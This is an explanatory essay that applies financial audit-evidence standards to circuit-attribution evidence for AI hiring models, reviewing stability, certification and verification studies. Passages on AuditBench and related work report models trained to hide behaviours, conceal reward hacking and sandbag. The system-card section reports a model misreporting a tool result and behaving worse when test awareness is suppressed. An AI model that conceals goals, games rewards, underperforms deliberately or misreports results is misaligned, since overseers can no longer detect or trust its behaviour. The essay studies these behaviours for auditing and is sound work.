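Auditors of company accounts routinely draw conclusions about transactions they have not examined, using evidence that mostly comes from the company itself. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out what evidence they need in ISA 500. The quotations and examples from ISA 500 below come from the UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 1105* covers the same subject.

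Both standards concern financial statements, so neither binds the auditor of the hiring model. An equivalent standard for AI does not seem close. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), "AI and cybersecurity assurance" was one of several topics proposed in June 2026 for a catalogue of technology matters that the board monitors. ISA 500 is also being revised. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for evaluating its relevance and reliability, with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final version.

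Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions that support an audit opinion. The table states the main requirements as questions about a circuit attribution.

| Requirement | What it means for accounts | Question about a circuit attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | There is enough evidence, given the risk and the quality of the evidence | Did the analyst test enough independent prompts to rule out the failure rate that matters? |
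| Relevance | The evidence bears on the claim under test | Do the prompts vary what the claim is about, and could the method have found a counterexample? |
| Reliability | The source and nature of the evidence justify trust | Did the analyst test the deployed model, and how accurate are the scores? |
| Independence of the source | Someone outside the company supplied the evidence | Who chose the prompts, the method and the cut-off? |
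| Reperformance | The auditor carries out the company's procedure independently | Does a second analyst reach the same conclusion? |
| Inconsistent evidence | The auditor resolves any conflict between sources | If another accepted method names different components, why? |

### More evidence or better evidence

Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. ISA 500 uses the milder "may not" instead of "cannot". Suppose an attention head changes an applicant's score by 0.40, but the gradient estimate of that change averages 0.01 because the head's attention is saturated. Using 100 times as many prompts would make the standard error a tenth as large, but the estimate would still average about 0.01.

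According to the FRC standard, consistent evidence from different sources, or of a different nature, ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. Agreement between EAP and EAP-IG gives only weak support of this kind, because both rely on gradients and the analyst usually runs them on the same prompts. Exact patching or a comparison of scores after changing names would add more assurance.

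How the analyst picks the prompts also limits the conclusion. An auditor may choose suspicious or unusual items, but the PCAOB doesn't allow the auditor to project the results to the whole population. In the hiring audit, it makes sense to test names that seem likely to cause trouble, but even if the model passes, the auditor still needs a random sample to estimate how often it fails on other applicants.

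### Looking for what the list leaves out

Relevance depends partly on the direction of the test. The FRC standard gives the example of accounts payable, the money a company owes its suppliers. To find out whether the company has overstated its debts, the auditor can check the debts it has recorded. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for example at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments.

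A circuit is like the list of debts. Patching each component in it can show that some don't belong there. But the claim that the hiring model ignores names could be false because of a component missing from the circuit, so the auditor has to search outside it. Evidence that a head contributes to the score also doesn't establish what the head does, just as evidence that inventory exists doesn't establish its value.

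AS 1105 adds timing and level of detail as criteria for evidence. The PCAOB amended the standard to put more emphasis on detail (Federal Register, 2024). A circuit analysis done before the company retrained its model may no longer apply, and an average over all applicants may be too coarse to support a claim about a small group.

Irrelevant technical evidence can be hard to spot in a finished report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same but changed the supporting evidence. Some of the evidence came from inside a second model, such as labelled features and the words predicted from its intermediate layers.

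Reports written from only notes on the passage averaged 3.87 citations. Those written from only internal evidence averaged 10.13, but reviewers rated their claims as less well tied to the text (3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.52). When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong passage, the reports still averaged 9.65 citations. Reviewers rated 39 of those 60 reports as largely correct in their conclusions but poor in their use of evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

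The experiment doesn't show that human auditors would make the same mistake. It also put internal evidence at a disadvantage, because the answers were in the passages and the auditor didn't need to know anything about the second model. But it suggests a useful check on a circuit filing, which is to ask whether the report's conclusions would change if someone replaced the circuit with one for another task.

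### Who produced the evidence?

Under both standards, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when the company has good controls over the information it produces. The hiring company's filing is weak on the first two criteria because the company's own analyst chose the prompts and ran the analysis. Good controls would include a record of which version of the model the analyst tested and which prompts they discarded.

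The FRC standard warns that even an independent source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge. For example, if an outside firm ran circuit software on its default settings without considering whether the corrupted prompts suited the claim, its evidence would be independent but of little use.

An appendix to AS 1105 covers work by a company's own specialist, such as a valuer. The auditor assesses the specialist's skill and the company's ability to influence the specialist's judgements, then evaluates the data, the significant assumptions and the methods. For a circuit, the data are the prompts and activations. One significant assumption is that swapping the name changes nothing else relevant, which would be false if the new name had more tokens and shifted the rest of the application. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, and it isn't clear whether a circuit analyst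 is one, but the same checks are sensible either way.

The auditor can also interview the analyst, but under AS 1105, questioning company staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts. By analogy, the analyst's explanation that a head "matches skills" needs to be supported by a test.

### Repeating the work

Both standards distinguish recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out a procedure that company staff originally performed. An auditor who loads the analyst's saved edge scores, applies the same cut-off and gets the same 200 edges is doing something close to recalculation. This would catch a coding slip, but it repeats every choice the analyst made.

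To reperform the analysis, the auditor would start from the model and the written procedure, draw new prompts and recompute the scores. The filing must therefore specify the corrupted inputs, the ablation, the metric, the rule for combining scores and the cut-off.

The company wants the auditor to accept a conclusion about names, so it matters most whether the two circuits support the same conclusion. A different set of edges doesn't necessarily mean that the analysis has failed, because two circuits could share few edges and still both include a route from the name to the score. They could also share 95% of their edges but differ on that route.

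Mahale says that an audit means "two auditors reach the same conclusion". The auditing standards allow more disagreement, because the FRC treats the sufficiency of evidence as a matter of professional judgement. Still, an auditor who reperforms the work and gets a conflicting result can't dismiss the difference as a matter of judgement.

### When methods conflict

Under AS 1105, if evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, the auditor "should perform the audit procedures necessary to resolve the matter". The auditor must also determine whether the conflict affects other parts of the audit. ISA 500 has a similar requirement, and the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, uses nearly identical wording.

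This requirement bears most directly on circuit attributions. Suppose EAP finds no component that carries the name, while exact patching finds a head that changes the score by 0.40. The auditor can't report only the EAP result. The auditor shouldn't average the two effects either, because no procedure has shown that the head's effect is 0.20. The auditor should run both methods on the same prompts with the same metric and look for the cause of the difference.

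If the cause is saturated attention, the auditor also has to recheck other parts of the filing. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces a note from an earlier edition of ISA 500 that a conflict may reveal that an individual item of evidence is unreliable. Every other claim that rests on a near-zero EAP score would now be in doubt, including claims about age or gender.

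Sometimes both results are valid, as can happen with noising and denoising, and the auditor can then resolve the conflict by stating which claim each result supports. If the auditor can't find the cause of the conflict, the circuit is not adequate evidence for the disputed claim. The auditor then needs another procedure, such as comparing scores after changing names, or has to leave the claim without a conclusion.

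The duty's weakness is that it depends on the auditor knowing about the conflict. A company could try all thirteen algorithms in CircuitKIT and file only the most flattering result. AS 1105 requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or to test the controls over it. For a circuit filing, that information should include a record of every analysis the company ran on the question. The FRC standard allows missing information to count as evidence, for example when management refuses a request for a written statement, so a refusal to hand over the record could count as evidence too.

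### What EU law asks for

A company might try to use a circuit to satisfy some provisions of the EU AI Act, which Mahale quotes from the text as amended in July 2026. Annex IV requires the "general logic" of a high-risk system and its algorithms (point 2(b)), and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs (point 2(e)). Article 86(1) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

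None of these provisions requires circuit-level evidence. The company could describe the general logic by explaining that the model reads an application and a job description, and that the company ranks applicants by the difference between two logits. A regulator might want more detail, but the wording doesn't require that detail to come from inside the model. A rejected applicant who asks for the main elements of the decision would probably learn more from "the job requires a licence that your application doesn't mention" than from a list of attention heads.

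The documentation duty doesn't apply to hiring systems yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The regulation's recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing conformity. Cuatrecasas also mentions a grace period, so the December date may not apply to a model that is already in use.

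It is less clear when Article 86 applies. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and dates that the amendments don't specifically address stay the same. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are delayed. It is therefore doubtful whether a rejected applicant could use the right before December 2027.

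The Act also does not necessarily require an outside auditor to review the filing. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own conformity without an independent body. An auditor may be examining the circuit because the company or one of its customers asked for an audit, and the terms of that engagement would determine what the auditor can see.

### What the auditor needs access to

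| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Change names and compare scores | Submit applications and read the exact scores |
| Measure effects by patching | Read and overwrite activations while the model runs |
| Run EAP, EAP-IG or a learned mask | Gradients as well as activations |
| Estimate how often a result fails | A representative sample of real applications |
| Reperform the company's analysis | The prompts, code and settings, plus the scores of parts left out of the circuit |

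A copy of the weights and the code to run the model would cover the first three rows, but the company may be unwilling to hand over the weights. Yoo describes earlier work that argues for controlled access to weights, activations and development records, because queries from outside can miss information needed to test a developer's claims. The auditor could, for example, submit patching experiments to run on the company's computers. Exact patching needs no gradients, so even an interface that exposes only activations would let the auditor check the components in dispute.

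The results would then be information produced by the company, and the auditor would have to verify that they came from the right model. The auditor would catch an accidental mismatch by sending the same applications to the interface and the live hiring system and comparing the scores, but this would not prove that the activations were genuine. For that, the auditor would need some control over the computers or a way to confirm which weights and code they were running.

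Data can be as hard to obtain as the model. An audit may need sensitive personal data to check whether the model treats groups differently, because names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. The recitals of the European Union regulation describe a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. The amendment extends that legal basis, which covered providers of high-risk systems, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The recital doesn't mention independent auditors, so the company may have to run that part of the test itself or bring the auditor in under the company's safeguards.

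### How much assurance?

Access and effort also determine how strong a conclusion the auditor can give. An audit of accounts aims at reasonable assurance, which the FRC standard defines as reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. The IAASB calls a review of interim accounts a limited assurance engagement. The reviewer does less work and typically concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

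For the hiring model, a limited conclusion might be that the auditor read the filing, questioned the analyst, repeated a few patches and found no sign that the model uses names. Reasonable assurance would require an estimate of how likely those procedures were to miss something. When comparing scores, the auditor can calculate part of that risk from the size of the random sample. When searching the model's components, the auditor would also need to know how often the method overlooks one that matters, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

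## Has circuit evidence passed that test?

Circuit evidence has not yet passed that test, and few studies have tested it. In the most direct attempt, an August 2026 preprint, Mahale asked how often two competent analysts with the same model and software would file different statements about the model. Audits of models with planted behaviours provide more favourable evidence, as do a developer's own safety reports, but most of that work used tools other than circuits.

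### One behaviour, 15,840 specifications

Mahale studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small and listed seven choices an analyst has to make. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Every option came from published software, and Mahale published the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

Five of the seven ablations can each use four kinds of corrupted prompts, and the other two use none, which makes 22 combinations. With seven scoring methods, two prompt wordings, five random prompt samples, four metrics and three cut-offs, the plan had 18,480 specifications. One scoring method crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. Mahale reported the error but did not fix it, because the study was also a test of the library.

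A short program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under Annex IV. The main version names the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The program always gives the same statement for the same circuit, so any difference between statements comes from the circuits.

Two numbers summarise how much the statements vary:

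modal share = share of specifications that give the most common statement

flip rate = share of pairs of specifications that give different statements

Suppose that seven of ten specifications give "early layers" and three give "late layers". The modal share is 0.70. The ten specifications form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so the flip rate is 21/45 = 0.47. Mahale calls a statement filable at a tolerance of α if

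modal share ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 0.20, the loosest in the plan, the modal share must be at least 0.80, so the example fails.

### Early layers or late layers?

Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement, and their flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement placed the behaviour in many components in the early layers. The modal share was 41.1%, about half of what the loosest tolerance requires. The second most common statement, with 28.5%, placed the behaviour in a few components in the late layers.

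Mahale says that these two statements contradict each other. They do if each is meant to describe the whole mechanism, but Wang and colleagues' published circuit has heads in both groups of layers, including duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 and name movers in layers 9 and 10. If a program has to name one group of layers, two incomplete circuits can produce two statements that are each only partly true. That is still a serious problem for an auditor, who would receive only one of them and could not tell what it left out.

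Requiring every analyst to make one of the choices in the same way doesn't solve the problem.

| Choice held fixed | Options in the plan | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Cut-off | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

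However, a standard could fix several choices. If it fixed all choices except the sample of prompts, two analysts would differ only in the prompts they drew. The flip rate of 73.2% therefore measures how much the statement depends on the analyst's choices. Reperformance allows much less freedom, because the auditor follows the company's written procedure.

Mahale also generated statements for people affected by a decision, which begin with the part of the input that matters most to the circuit. These statements are the closest the study comes to the hiring company's claim about names. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, had a flip rate of 39.5% and a modal share of 72.9%.

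### The effect of circuit size

Much of the headline flip rate comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The cut-off rule produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% of the surviving specifications were at one of those two extremes. A circuit with 10,000 edges is nearly a third of the graph.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovered circuits carry some information about the model.

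The 27.1% is itself an average of two very different groups, as the flip rates for the full statement show.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate among circuits of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58%, depending on size |
| 500 to 2,000 | 928 | 43–57%, depending on size |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% |

The largest circuits always led to the same statement, which lowers the average. The flip rate was 51% for circuits of 200 edges, a more typical size for a published circuit. Size differences therefore inflate the 73.2% figure, but the 27.1% figure understates the disagreement an auditor should expect.

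Differences in circuit size also account for the low overlap the study reports, a median Jaccard index of 0.04. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can't have an index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Given the circuit sizes in this study, the median could not have exceeded 0.05 even if every larger circuit had contained every smaller one.

The mean index is more informative, at 0.14 out of a possible 0.29. Mahale also found that only 1% of pairs had an index above 0.8. Two circuits must be the same size to score that high, and about a fifth of all pairs meet that condition, so roughly one same-size pair in twenty agrees that closely. Even after allowing for size, these circuits differ a great deal.

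### How much weight can the study bear?

This single-author preprint covers one model, one task and one family of gradient methods. It provides no direct evidence about ACDC, learned masks or exact patching. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, which has a different architecture, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August. No result seems to have come out since.

Under the cut-off rule, 52% of the specifications had no acceptable circuit and dropped out. Comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing the circuit, lost 0.3% of its specifications, while sufficiency, which is based on how well the circuit works alone, lost 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for just over half of the results instead of the planned quarter. Mahale disclosed this, but the flip rate still describes an odd mixture of analysts, most of whom judged their circuits by the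 effect of removing them.

Counting every specification equally is also questionable. In the example with seven "early" and three "late" statements, suppose a software library adds ten slight variations on one of the "late" specifications. "Late" then becomes the most common statement, with 13 of 20, without any new evidence about the model. Some published options are also worse than others, and an auditor might reasonably give less weight to zero ablation, for instance.

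A false statement can pass the filability rule if the methods agree on it. If every scoring method underestimates the same saturated attention head, every circuit could omit it, and "no component carries the name" would have a modal share of 100%. A company could also pass by filing something vague, such as "some components contribute more than others". A high modal share therefore shows only that the tested methods agree, though a low one is still a good reason to doubt a statement.

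### Do the circuits work differently?

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that its differing circuits were largely interchangeable. Mahale tried to answer this objection by comparing circuits prompt by prompt. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

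Kappa can't support that conclusion here because, when computed on right and wrong answers, it depends on which prompts the circuits fail on, not on how they reach correct answers. Suppose two circuits use the same mechanism, but each lacks a few minor edges and fails on 5% of prompts. If their failures are unrelated, they agree as often as chance predicts, so κ is zero, even though replacing one circuit with the other would not change the accuracy.

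Many of the circuits also hardly worked. The smallest chose the right one of two names on about 51% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Two circuits that can't do the task should have a κ near zero, whatever their edges. Accuracy rose to 95% for the largest circuits, but κ did not exceed 0.047 at any size.

The paper also doesn't state whether both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. With two wordings and five samples, only about a tenth of the pairs started from the same set of prompts. If Mahale compared verdicts on different prompts, κ would be close to zero even for identical circuits.

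The two studies can therefore both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC and also replicated its main result on subject–verb agreement. In the larger models it tested, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 2–15% for circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, a gradient method. Mahale used only gradient methods, so some of the differences between those circuits may arise because the circuits fail at the task. A fairer comparison would keep only the circuits that can do the task, run them on the same prompts, and compare their logit differences.

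Mahale also reports that statements disagree more often than the circuits' verdicts do (73% of pairs compared with 40%). This does not hold when size is fixed. At six of the ten sizes the gap was smaller than the planned threshold of 10 percentage points, and at five the verdicts disagreed more often than the statements.

### Reports that misuse internal evidence

Even stable evidence is of little use if the person writing the audit report can't tell what it supports. Yoo's experiment produced 600 reports under ten evidence conditions. Sixty of them were based on internal evidence from the wrong passage, and 39 of those were still largely correct.

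The internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B and included feature labels, predicted words, the effects of steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations), and plain-language guesses about what activations represent. It did not include circuits. The reports relied heavily on the readable parts, citing 93% of the feature labels provided, and 96% when the labels belonged to the wrong passage.

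Yoo also ran activation patching on Gemma, but did not give the results to the model that wrote the reports. The patching tested how Gemma judges whether a rule requires, permits or forbids something. At the last token of the prompt, it restored about 20% of the right answer's margin in layer 7 and 14% in layer 8, both above the study's threshold of 9%. No layer passed the threshold when the prompt was framed differently, or when the question was who holds authority under a rule. The causal evidence was therefore much narrower than the labels implied.

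Reports that combined internal evidence with notes on the passage scored highest for usefulness, at 4.92 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for notes alone. Evidence was also misused more often in the combined reports. They were based on a package about seven times as large, so the gain may not come from the internal evidence itself.

### Models with planted behaviours

A more realistic test is to plant a problem in a model and ask an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

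Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three use a second model to write many varied prompts, without needing access to the audited model's activations.

The agent also tried five tools that read or change activations. These included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, and activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

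Internal tools did help in some cases. For one of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it found the behaviour in 15 audits with each of two tools that only write prompts.

None of the 13 set-ups in AuditBench used a circuit attribution, which is understandable because circuit methods need a known behaviour, matched prompts and a metric, and the agent's task was to discover the behaviour. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against circuits and no evidence for them. A better trial would give auditors a specific suspicion, such as "this model uses applicants' names", and compare how often they reach the right conclusion with and without circuits.

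Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier exercises. In one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective, and three of four teams of auditors discovered it. This shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but not which tools led them to it. AuditBench uses two techniques from the study, and both work through prompts alone. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Internal evidence could be valuable in such cases, though it wouldn't necessarily have to come from circuits.

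### System cards

The clearest practical use of circuit evidence is in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model misreported a tool's result. The tool had returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed it had returned 491, which was the correct answer.

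Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was lying. They built an attribution graph, a form of circuit evidence, and found that the tool's result and an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question were competing influences on its final answer. The answer it had already worked out had the stronger influence, and Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted it without intending to deceive.

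This is a good example of using a circuit to investigate conflicting evidence. The graph suggested a specific alternative to deception, which the feature labels alone had not done. But it mainly shows where the number 491 came from, and a model that intended to deceive would also have needed a source for the number. Anthropic found that features for deception became active after the model gave the answer, and an activation oracle described the response as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the misreporting only afterwards. That is plausible, but one graph of one episode can't show how often the same explanation holds.

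Other internal evidence in the card did not use circuits. When early versions of the model unexpectedly switched languages, Anthropic used activation oracles and a feature to show that the model had inferred the user's native language long before it switched. To study whether the model behaved better because it recognised tests, the researchers suppressed activation directions associated with being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately when they suppressed one of these directions, an effect the ordinary tests would not have revealed.

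Anthropic also refers to feature comparisons and steering experiments in its 2025 system cards. In one comparison, Anthropic found that features linked to recognising tests had become much more active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic used gradient attributions to pick out important features in its work on the later Claude Mythos Preview. This is closer to circuit attribution, but selecting features doesn't trace how they affect each other.

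These examples come from one developer, which did the internal analysis itself. Outside groups also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but the findings they contributed to the card concern the model's behaviour. The card shows a simplified diagram of the graph for the misreported result, which is not enough for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis.

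## What standards should an attribution meet before an audit relies on it?

If Anthropic published the full graph behind its misreported answer, outsiders could repeat the analysis, but they still would not know how far to trust it. Researchers have proposed standards for what an analyst should disclose, how stable a circuit should be and what someone can prove about it. Most of these researchers had scientific papers in mind, so each proposal needs testing against the claims an audit has to settle.

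### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want any paper that makes a causal claim about a model's internals to disclose what the claim depends on. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only describes an association.
2. Name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that gets from the experiment to the cause.
3. Number the assumptions in a section of their own, with the reasons and evidence for each.
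4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal route, patching does not activate a dormant route, and the task metric measures the property of interest. A large patching effect does not test the first two, because the effect may pass through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They object to papers that report such a measurement as if it established the assumption. The hiring company would be doing this if it offered a faithfulness score of 0.95 as proof that its circuit is the mechanism.

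Their evidence that papers neglect assumptions is weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found none, although it used a single coder and a non-random sample.

In their main example, Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues should have listed the completeness of the IOI circuit as an assumption and tested it. But Wang and colleagues did test it, and the circuit failed in the worst cases. A numbered list of assumptions would still have helped, because it would have linked that failure to the claim it undermines.

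Lin and Liu accept that disclosure could turn into boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for it. An auditor can ask whether a disclosed assumption could be false and whether the filing states what evidence would show that. "We assume that our metric is appropriate" fails this test, but "We assume that swapping the name changes nothing else, and a change in the number of tokens would count against this" passes, and the auditor can check the token count in minutes.

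### A minimum for agreement

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a reporting threshold of 0.8 for a circuit's mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. If a circuit scores below that, the analyst should attach a caveat. They want the field to debate the figure.

Only one of their own eight combinations of model and task passes, and its circuit has a single edge. The verdict also depends on how the analyst resamples. On newly generated datasets, three of the eight pass and a fourth scores 0.80 after rounding. GPT-2 small on IOI fails under the bootstrap but passes on new data. In theory, two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so the conflict should be explained before anyone uses the bar to accept or reject a filing.

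The mean index can also be high when resamples split between two unrelated circuits. Suppose 89 of 100 resamples give one circuit and the other 11 all give a second circuit that shares nothing with the first. Of the 4,950 pairs of resamples, 3,971 match perfectly and the rest have no overlap, so the mean is 0.80. The analyst would report a stable circuit, although 11 resamples gave a different mechanism. The filing should therefore include the distribution of the index as well as its mean.

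Stable circuits can also fail to reproduce the model's behavior. For Llama-3.2-1B on subject–verb agreement, circuits from new datasets had a mean index of 0.80, but they gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of prompts. Large circuits can also overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 89% of a model's edges would reach 0.8. The 0.8 threshold therefore makes sense only for small circuits that have already passed a faithfulness test.

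### Review that continues after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a standard for the process of checking. It calls for a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms that would not fill a paper, and where the advice that proves useful hardens into guidelines. The examples it gives are still general:

- Test explanations on held-out and counterfactual inputs.
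- Use random or complete samples of the data, and report the failures.
- Run the method on a null baseline, such as a model with shuffled weights, and check that the result gets worse.
- Support descriptive claims with interventions.
- For activation patching, use several kinds of prompts and record how the outcome varies.

A null baseline, such as running the same method on a model with shuffled weights, would be the easiest standard for circuit studies to add. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit in the shuffled model, the circuit it found in the original model is not evidence of anything that model learned.

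The paper also proposes tracking which claims rest on which experiments and assumptions. This would help an auditor who finds that one gradient score is wrong work out what else in the filing depends on it. The paper cites GRADE, a framework that rates the certainty of medical studies, as a precedent for graded evidence. A similar rating would suit circuits better than a simple pass, since a circuit can be strong evidence of presence but poor evidence of absence.

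Alongside its proposals, the paper warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Public review can improve the methods, but it is hard to use in company audits, because a company is unlikely to publish its own model's circuit and an auditor with a deadline can't wait for volunteers to examine it.

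### Proving that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a measured average. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the algorithm on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
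3. Keep an edge if it enters more than a share τ of the circuits, rule it out if it is missing from more than a share τ, and otherwise abstain. (A statistical test allows for the limited number of runs.)

The guarantee holds for up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Replacing r prompts can change the result only in runs where at least one replaced prompt survives deletion. All r are deleted with probability pʳ, so an edge's share of the circuits can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the prompts guarantees this for up to 1 replaced prompt, and deleting 99% guarantees it for up to 59.

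The argument proves that an edge the method kept would still win a majority vote after the edits, but not that the method would keep it again. With p = 0.6, an edge's share of the circuits could fall from 96% to 56% after one replacement, which is still a majority but below τ, so the method would abstain. Anani and colleagues write that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged", which is more than their proof establishes. A second analyst with slightly different prompts could get a different certified circuit without contradicting the proof.

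The largest guarantees also need care. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and certified up to 59 edits by randomly deleting, on average, 99% of the prompts in each run. This leaves an average of one prompt per run, and none in 37% of runs. An edge that never appears in the circuits from those empty runs can appear in at most 63% of all circuits, which is below every threshold τ they used. The certified result therefore depends on how the software handles a run with no prompts, and a filing should state how it does so.

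The procedure removes many edges that have little effect. On IOI, the best certified circuit contained 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges and the best EAP-IG circuit 30%, and both answered every test prompt correctly. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues chose τ and p by the accuracy of the results, which makes the comparison look somewhat more favorable than it should. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary analysis, because the software can reuse the calculations for each prompt.

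The model may still use an edge that the method rules out. If EAP underestimates the same saturated attention head on every prompt, the method will rule out that head's edges with high confidence. Stability can preserve this error. If the result is guaranteed to withstand 50 edits, adding 50 applicants whose scores depend on an edge could not reverse the majority vote against it.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

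Formal verification addresses what a circuit does instead of which parts it contains. A verifier is a program that calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous region, including inputs nobody has tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, so that a verifier can limit the difference between their outputs. They use this to prove two properties:

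- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input within a small distance of the tested ones.
- Patching robustness means that the circuit's output on the tested inputs stays within δ of the model's, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, provided that some input in the region could produce those values.

Of these proposals, patching robustness comes closest to proving absence. It covers all the parts outside the circuit together, so it would detect a pair of heads that can replace each other, which patching one head at a time would miss.

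Hadad and colleagues demonstrated this only on small image models. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, finding an input-robust circuit took 2,971 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for a search that checked sampled inputs. All of the slower method's circuits were robust, because it removes a part only if the proof still holds. The faster search's circuits matched the model on the sampled inputs, but only 46.5% of them were robust.

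They also show how a circuit can pass a minimality test even though most of it is unnecessary. Suppose a model outputs x₂, and a circuit uses XOR to combine three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy gives the wrong output, so each seems necessary, but removing both leaves x₂, the right answer. An auditor who removes parts one at a time would accept all three.

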